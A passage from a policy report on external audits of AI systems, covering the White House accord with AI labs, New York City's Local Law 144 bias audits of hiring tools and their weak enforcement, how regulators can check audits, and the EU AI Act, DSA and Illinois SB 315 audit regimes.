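3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits.

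Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

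This order is awkward because the companies may hire auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will apply. The companies also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Few thorough audits are likely to be ready by then, so the first reviews may have to rely mostly on reports from the companies' own staff.

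The White House statement describes the external auditor's job as helping "to monitor model safety", which could also cause confusion because continuous monitoring is part of the company's own controls. An auditor who ran that monitoring would later have to judge their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and stricter qualifications could help it against competitors without accreditation. The objection is still sound, because the accord's wording would allow a company to hire as its auditor a firm that helped design its controls.

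Anthropic's own standard, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators need expertise in advanced models and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluators. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

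Whether an auditor counts as independent can depend on the definition, as Accenture's case shows. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic and could meet Anthropic's test. But the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and a partnership of this size seems hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic and Accenture could help readers judge by disclosing how much the partnership is worth and whether the evaluators work on it.

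### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

New rules are increasing demand for auditors, and no one has shown that supply can keep up. Besides the accord, Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of major developers. While California was considering AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. The Assembly committee replied that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools, and that more would follow as demand grew.

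The committee's reply is more convincing for hiring tools than for advanced models. A bias audit mostly requires statistics, careful handling of data and some knowledge of employment law. Many people have these skills or could learn them in months. Testing an advanced model can require experts in cybersecurity, biology or interpretability (the study of a model's internals), and AI developers compete to hire the same people. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

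Independence rules further shrink the pool of auditors. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and has also worked with OpenAI and other developers. The ban under discussion on working at two companies at once would force an organisation like METR to choose among them. If each of the six signatories wanted several expert evaluators with no other business in the industry, there might not be enough.

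Teams that combine technical evaluators and traditional auditors could help. Desai points out that the evaluators understand models and attacks, while the auditors know how to check controls and evidence. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests. Desai also warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers, so the requirements should depend on the risk.

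Accepting less qualified auditors to meet a deadline would be a mistake. If qualified auditors are scarce, regulators should begin with the systems that can do the most harm and publish a schedule for the rest. A company that can't find a suitable auditor in time could commission a narrower audit and state plainly what the auditor didn't check. That would be more useful to the public than a broad approval from unqualified auditors.

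## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It has enforced the requirement, Local Law 144, since 5 July 2023. The law is an unusually well-documented example of compulsory AI auditing. Researchers have studied the audits that employers published, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, has examined the city's enforcement.

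### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), this includes remote jobs that report mainly to a New York office. The employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for bias. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, because the city can regulate local employers but not developers based elsewhere.

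The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers, though the employer chooses the auditor.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, using selection rates if the tool selects applicants or the share scoring above the median if the tool only scores them. The groups are the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories used in federal employment reports, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 ratios. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

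The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants whose group is unknown and the date it started using the tool. It must also tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which characteristics the tool considers. In the notice, the employer must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wright and colleagues point out that it need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

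Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a single violation at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day.

### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for bias audits. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But other discrimination laws still apply. A rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence in a lawsuit, and publishing it gives the employer no legal protection.

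The city also keeps no central repository of audits. Anyone who wants to compare them has to search employers' websites one at a time.

The most serious gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rule applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

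Suppose two employers use the same program to score résumés. One weights the score at 40%, the interview at 35% and references at 25%. The other weights the score and the interview at 40% each and references at 20%. If neither uses the score to overrule people, only the first employer needs an audit, although both give the score the same weight. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

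### The search for audit reports

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked what they found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

The study covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some summaries cover only the 267 employers that had open jobs in New York at the time, so their figures differ.

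| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The researchers drew their sample mainly from organisations that had hired Cornell graduates and from leading providers of internships, so these percentages don't describe New York employers in general. They also added employers identified in a pilot search for audit reports, which probably raised the rate. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

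Outsiders can't tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law, because a missing report isn't necessarily a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a visible report may not use a hiring tool at all, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an unfavourable audit that it chose not to publish. Researchers therefore can't count the employers that break the law.

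Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The law relies on job seekers to act on what they learn, for instance by avoiding an employer whose tool looks biased. The students' experience suggests that few could do this. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood a poor impact ratio would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer.

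### What the published audits found

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors, since a report can contain a separate audit for each combination of tool and job. The collection covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference does not measure evasion.

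In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, never by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues' results look much more favourable. Removing duplicates from their 18 reports left 13, with 386 impact ratios. They report that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but also that only nine were below it, which would make the share above 0.8 nearly 98%.

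These figures are compatible with the 53% because they count different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit can have 23 chances to produce one. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%

With nine low ratios in 386, or 2.3%, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The observed 53% lies between the two estimates. This check is rough because the ratios in an audit are not independent, some audits omit small groups, and the two studies used different samples. But it shows that half of all audits can contain a low ratio even when a large majority of ratios are good.

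Neither figure shows how common bias is among hiring tools, because employers with bad results may not publish them. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues describe, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, of the tools violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when they asked.

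It can be rational for an employer to withhold a report, because the possible fine for not publishing is modest and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The employer's lawyers may therefore see breaking the city's law as the safer option, especially if the city seldom checks.

### Problems with the calculations

Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. In one report, the auditor had apparently ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the group for comparison. This is understandable, since a tiny group can have a very high rate by luck, but leaving it out can change the result. For example, if a tiny group has a selection rate of 50% and two large groups have rates of 40% and 33%, the last group's ratio is 0.66 if the auditor divides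 by the highest rate and 0.83 if the auditor leaves out the tiny group.

For two of the tools, being selected was bad for the applicant. One looks for plagiarism in coding tests, so a high "selection rate" for a group means that the tool flags many of its members as possible cheats. A reader who didn't notice this would think the group flagged most often was the most favoured.

Many reports left out basic information. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job. Some tables had selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside them.

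Reports from different employers sometimes contained identical results. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on some of the same analyses. This may have been legal, because the rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. But a reader could mistake similar results at four companies for four separate confirmations.

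### Missing and artificial data

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where every applicant with missing details belonged to the group in question and none was selected.

The 70% figure counts every ratio that could be below 0.8 in its own worst case. It is not an estimate of how many are really that low, because the same unknown applicants can't all be Black for one ratio and all Asian for the next. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. They doubt that this assumption is realistic either, but both results show that the published ratios are less certain than they look.

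The rules also permit "test data", which don't come from real use of the tool, if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. Some auditors used test data in ways that defeated the purpose of the audit. In one case, the applicants' scores were random numbers. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the groups' expected selection rates are equal, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

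Misleading labels made these problems worse. One vendor's online dashboard graded its audit results green, yellow or red, and every result was green, although the audit used only test data. BABL AI, the auditing company where Lam and colleagues work, said tools had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on any standard.

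### The auditors' side

In auditors' defence, the law decided much of this for them. It requires them to use the median for scoring tools, a method Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI had criticised before enforcement began. It also allows them to use pooled data and exclude small groups. Auditors can't force applicants to state their race or clients to publish the report.

Employers usually rent their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data or how the tool works internally. Auditors told researchers they had serious trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law's vague wording would let less careful competitors pick favourable data and still claim to comply.

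The word "passed" can also be defended, because in Lam and colleagues' criterion audit it means only that the company met the listed requirements, not that the tool treats groups equally.

These replies excuse much of the auditors' conduct, but not all of it. No rule required an auditor to use random scores, and an auditor without usable data can decline to give a result. Auditors can also publish more than the law requires.

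### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

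DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own formal procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

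The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The city had no repository of the audits it required, so its regulator depended on outside researchers to find them. All 32 companies had published audits, so this review could not detect employers that had published none.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two in the period the Comptroller examined. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process with 12 calls to the city's 311 line. Only three went to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, and DLA Piper also reports that 75% were misrouted. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Twelve calls give only a rough estimate of the failure rate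 (95% interval of about 43% to 95%), but they are enough to show that a low complaint count is poor evidence of compliance. Applicants also have little reason to complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it on them.

The agency had reasons for doing so little. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then led the agency, told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. Mayuga described the agency's approach as "education-first". When a city gives a technical law to a consumer agency without paying for technical staff, the agency's reviews are likely to miss most of the problems.

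DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to file a complaint, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

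Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it does allow proactive enforcement. DCWP attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources rather than a lack of legal authority, which suggests that the Comptroller is right.

### What changed in 2026

The city's leadership and priorities changed in 2026, but there is no sign that the audit rules did. As archived in July 2026, NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the city's page for the rule, still showed the version that took effect in July 2023.

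Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn was warning companies of the agency's tougher approach in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). DCWP has since gained more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

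A City Council bill introduced in May would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The portal would help people whose calls are now misrouted, but not those who don't know that a tool rejected them.

It is less clear how much of the new effort has gone to hiring audits. Many of DCWP's best-known initiatives this year concern prices, fees and subscriptions. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and the Comptroller found that such actions were rare. A larger staff makes enforcement more likely, but the best evidence of change would be a DCWP investigation of employers that have published no audit.

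### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws, several of which would cost little. Employers would submit each audit to the regulator, which would publish all of them on one site. Employers would also have to keep old audits online. Some employers and auditors now post each new report at the same web address as the last, which erases the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

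A permanent archive would also show which employers have stopped auditing their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. An employer with no follow-up report may have stopped using its tool, but a regulator with a complete archive would know which employers to ask.

Each audit would be in a machine-readable format and include the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data cover. The researchers had to extract many results from PDF files and web pages, sometimes by hand. With a standard format, a regulator could automatically find late audits, ratios above 1 and selection rates that don't match the counts.

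Auditors would also report the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, and the range of impact ratios possible given the missing data. The selection rate would narrow that range without requiring anyone to disclose their race. Other recommendations include measures at all the cut-offs employers might use, better access for auditors, and clear guidelines for when an auditor may declare that a tool has passed.

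Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to cover more groups, including older, disabled and pregnant applicants. The case for this is strong, since discrimination against all three groups is a long-standing problem in hiring. Such audits would be harder to do well, because many people won't tell a prospective employer about a disability or pregnancy. The tables could have more missing entries than results, so for these groups a law might do better to require paired tests with invented applications.

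None of these changes would end null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would still submit nothing. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit. A cheaper alternative would be to require employers claiming an exemption to file a short signed statement that names the tool and gives the reason. The regulator could check a sample of the claims, and an employer that filed neither an audit nor a statement would have no easy excuse if an investigator found it using a scoring tool.

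Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give employers a reason to fix a biased tool instead of just reporting on it. But it would also give them more reason to hide a bad result or hire a lenient auditor. A city that adopts a minimum should therefore first require employers to file every completed audit, including unfavourable ones, and require auditors to send their reports directly to the regulator.

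## How regulators use audits

Regulators have to check audits as well as collect them, as the State Comptroller's re-examination of New York's hiring audits showed.

### One audit and many audits

A regulator can use a single audit to determine whether a stated claim held for one version of a system over one period. The audit of the warehouse hiring tool in the earlier example supports the claim that version 3.2 met the four-fifths rule on the 2025 records, but it does not support conclusions about version 4 or about an employer with a different cut-off.

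A regulator with many comparable audits can look for recurring faults, which often have a common cause. If most audits of benefits tools lack outcomes for claimants who were not investigated, a record-keeping rule would probably do more good than warning each agency separately.

A regulator can also look for outliers, though some will be due to luck. Suppose 100 hiring tools all have a true impact ratio of 0.9, and each audit has about as much data as the warehouse example. About five audits would still produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance. An outlier is therefore a good reason to test again before imposing a fine.

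Audits can also help a regulator set realistic thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way but sets no deadline. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that Facebook's audit revealed the company's working definition of "timely" as 72 hours. If other platforms' audits showed that they manage 24 hours, the regulator would have a strong argument that 72 is too slow. Such comparisons show what companies can achieve, which may still fall short of what the public should accept.

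Regulators' use of audits depends on auditors recording the same things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms for a single duty, letting users label paid posts. The reports varied significantly in how they documented compliance, so an apparent difference between two platforms might come from their auditors instead. A regulator could check for this by occasionally having a second auditor examine the same platform.

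### Re-performance

Re-performance means repeating part of an audit to see whether its findings hold. The quickest way is to recalculate the published figures from the raw counts, which takes minutes and would have shown that the selection rates in some New York reports didn't match the numbers printed beside them. The regulator can also trace a sample of the counts back to the system's logs, or run the whole test again on new cases.

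If a check doesn't match the audit's result, the regulator should interpret the difference according to the data the check used. A recalculation from the same records should give the same answer, so the auditor has to explain any difference. A test on new cases will nearly always give a somewhat different answer.

Suppose the regulator repeats the warehouse audit on the next few months of applications. The tool selects 100 of 250 applicants from group A (40%) and 38 of 125 from group B (30.4%), so the impact ratio is 0.76, compared with 0.85 in the original audit. On the logarithmic scale, the two results differ by 0.11, with a standard error of √(0.073² + 0.156²), or about 0.17. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, so the new result doesn't discredit the original audit. But the regulator has a reason to keep collecting data, since both samples are compatible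 with a true ratio below 0.8.

Repeating an auditor's tests can't reveal problems that those tests don't cover. A regulator with a small budget might therefore spend part of it on repeating the auditor's tests and part on one test the auditor left out, such as checking whether recruiters ever overrule a hiring tool.

### How to read an audit

A regulator can work through an audit report in six steps.

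1. Compare the scope with actual use. The regulator asks the deployer for its current version, settings and cut-off, and checks them against the report. An audit of warehouse jobs is weak evidence about a tool that now screens drivers.
2. List what the auditee refused to show. There may be an innocent reason for a refusal, but the regulator often has legal powers that the auditor lacked, and these items are a good place to use them.
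3. Work out how far the missing data could move the result. If the unknown applicants could bring a ratio of 0.85 down to 0.62, the regulator shouldn't treat the tool as having passed.
4. Find out who chose and paid the auditor, and what other business they do together. Payment by the auditee is so common that it can't be grounds for ignoring an audit, but it is a reason to check more of it.
5. Repeat a sample. At a minimum, the regulator recalculates the main result and traces some records to the logs.
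6. Decide what to do.

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A clear fault that the company can correct | Demand a fix by a set date, then a new test | A lender's refusal notices leave out missed payments |
| Refused access, or figures that the regulator can't reproduce | Investigate | A vendor has no logs for the month with the most complaints |
| Serious harm that would continue during an investigation | Restrict or suspend the use | A benefits tool is cutting off eligible people |
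| The same fault at many companies, or a test that misses an obvious harm | Revise the rule | A required measure hides gaps at the cut-offs employers really use |

Suspending a tool can also do harm. If a hospital switches off a mediocre sepsis alert, it may lose some early warnings and gain nothing. Before suspending a tool, the regulator should ask what staff would do without it, and whether that would be better for the people affected.

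### Three laws compared

Legislators have given outside auditors very different roles.

| | EU AI Act | DSA, Article 37 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the check | Usually the provider itself | An outside auditor | An outside auditor |
| Who pays | The provider | The platform | The developer |
| Criteria | The Act's requirements | The duties in the DSA | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework |
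| When | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Every year | Every year |
| Start | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products | First reports in late 2024 | January 2028 |

### The EU AI Act

A provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, before selling a high-risk system in the EU. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses it lists, including hiring, credit, education and public benefits. The provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, and signs a declaration of conformity. This is a first-party audit, so no outsider has to examine a hiring tool or a welfare model before it is used on people.

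Outside bodies assess some other systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied approved technical standards. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in existing product law, which often involves an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept this division between self-assessment and outside assessment. Its list of specialities for outside bodies covers products and three kinds of biometric system, but not hiring, credit or benefits.

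The omnibus also postponed the Act's main duties to the dates in the table. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervision and conformity assessment. An article in the National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the change for a general pause.

The rule on older systems may matter more than the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but other systems have no such deadline. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for as long as it does not significantly change the tool's design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

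A provider may also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must then document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can request the document. Employers in New York who decide that they are exempt don't have to give anyone their reasons.

Because providers assess themselves, regulators have to do most of their checking after launch. National authorities supervise most systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a small vendor's tool built on the same model.

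For systems that the AI Office supervises, the omnibus lets the office's officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how its system works. They can also appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

The omnibus includes an arrangement like the Gujarat experiment. When a system the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to an approved body that acts on its behalf. The provider pays that body but doesn't choose it. Few systems will qualify, but the same arrangement could work for hiring and benefits tools if the EU ever required outside assessments of them.

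### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The Commission designates a service as very large if it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Outside checks were needed. Critics had often questioned the data platforms published about themselves, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an analysis of nineteen of the audit reports.

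Two rounds of audit reports have come out, in late 2024 and late 2025. By Compact's count, nearly every platform received a negative overall opinion in both rounds.

The results for individual duties look much better than the overall results. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures are consistent with the poor overall results. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would fail at least one, and so get a negative overall opinion, about 95% of the time.

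The fall in negative opinions doesn't prove that platforms improved. KPMG's shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. X replaced the critical FTI Consulting with the more reticent BDO, and a switch like this lowers the share of negative opinions even if the platform changes nothing. According to Albert, only two of the original nineteen services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors.

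Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and found that the auditors had avoided many of the hard questions. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating them. For the others, it generally used the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

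Auditors can miss a breach of a legal duty if they don't work out what the duty requires. Large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it, so users could not effectively opt out of profiling. EY's audit reports did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects that EY never asked whether the law requires the choice to last.

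The audits were even weaker on algorithms. EY examined parts of YouTube's recommendation system but said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can do more under the same law. FTI applied readability tests to X's terms of service to see whether they were as clear as the law requires. X also claimed to have assessed data-related risks, but couldn't produce the assessment when FTI asked for it. X may comply less than other platforms, so its larger number of faults doesn't prove that FTI was the better auditor. But an auditor who only checked for a written policy might not have discovered that the assessment was missing.

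The Commission has used the audits partly as a source of general information. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first risk assessments and audits for the most prominent and recurrent risks. This is a sensible way to use many reports at once, though it is less likely to identify risks that auditors declined to examine.

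The audits' effect on enforcement is harder to see. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had opened the investigation that led to the fine in 2023, before any audit reports were public, and Albert notes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own legal findings. At the time of the fine, the Commission was still investigating X's handling of systemic risks, the subject of FTI's most critical conclusions.

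The audits may soon have a larger role. According to the omnibus's preamble, they and the platforms' risk assessments are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into very large platforms. If auditors keep declining to give assurance on algorithms, the AI Office will learn little about that AI from the audits. The Commission could prevent this by stating that an audit without tests of the main algorithms is incomplete.

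### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

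Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, though they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding later or for anyone else to repeat the work.

The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

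The redactions are a serious weakness. Under the bill's engrossed text, officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, on grounds such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The bill exempts any unredacted report officials hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but its audit rules don't entitle them to one. Under the DSA, by contrast, the Commission receives the complete report.

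The audit also tests developers partly against standards they write themselves. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

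Opponents of the Illinois bill focused on who could be an auditor. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, says he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Legislators then required auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience with experts in the safety of advanced models. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, still objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The 2028 start date leaves some time to build one. Virginia is also looking at the supply of auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

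### Federal proposals

At the federal level, outside audits were still only proposed or voluntarily promised in September 2026, when the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed the bills, executive actions and industry plans. The proposals differ on who should check AI systems. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme for advanced models.

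The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address a weakness in the Illinois and California laws, which let companies choose their own auditors.

To prepare for federal action, Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if officials find that it is at least roughly as strict and also requires independent audits. A voluntary promise such as the White House accord would probably not qualify.

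### The false-comfort objection

Critics argue that compulsory audits give false comfort. People who hear that an outside firm has checked a system may assume it is safe, and officials may put off checking it themselves. Responsibility can also shift from the regulator to private firms. In the Facebook audit, Meta defined the law's vague terms and EY measured Meta against those definitions. If the Commission simply accepted the result, nobody with public authority would have decided what the law requires. The industry group TechNet made a related complaint in Illinois, saying private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

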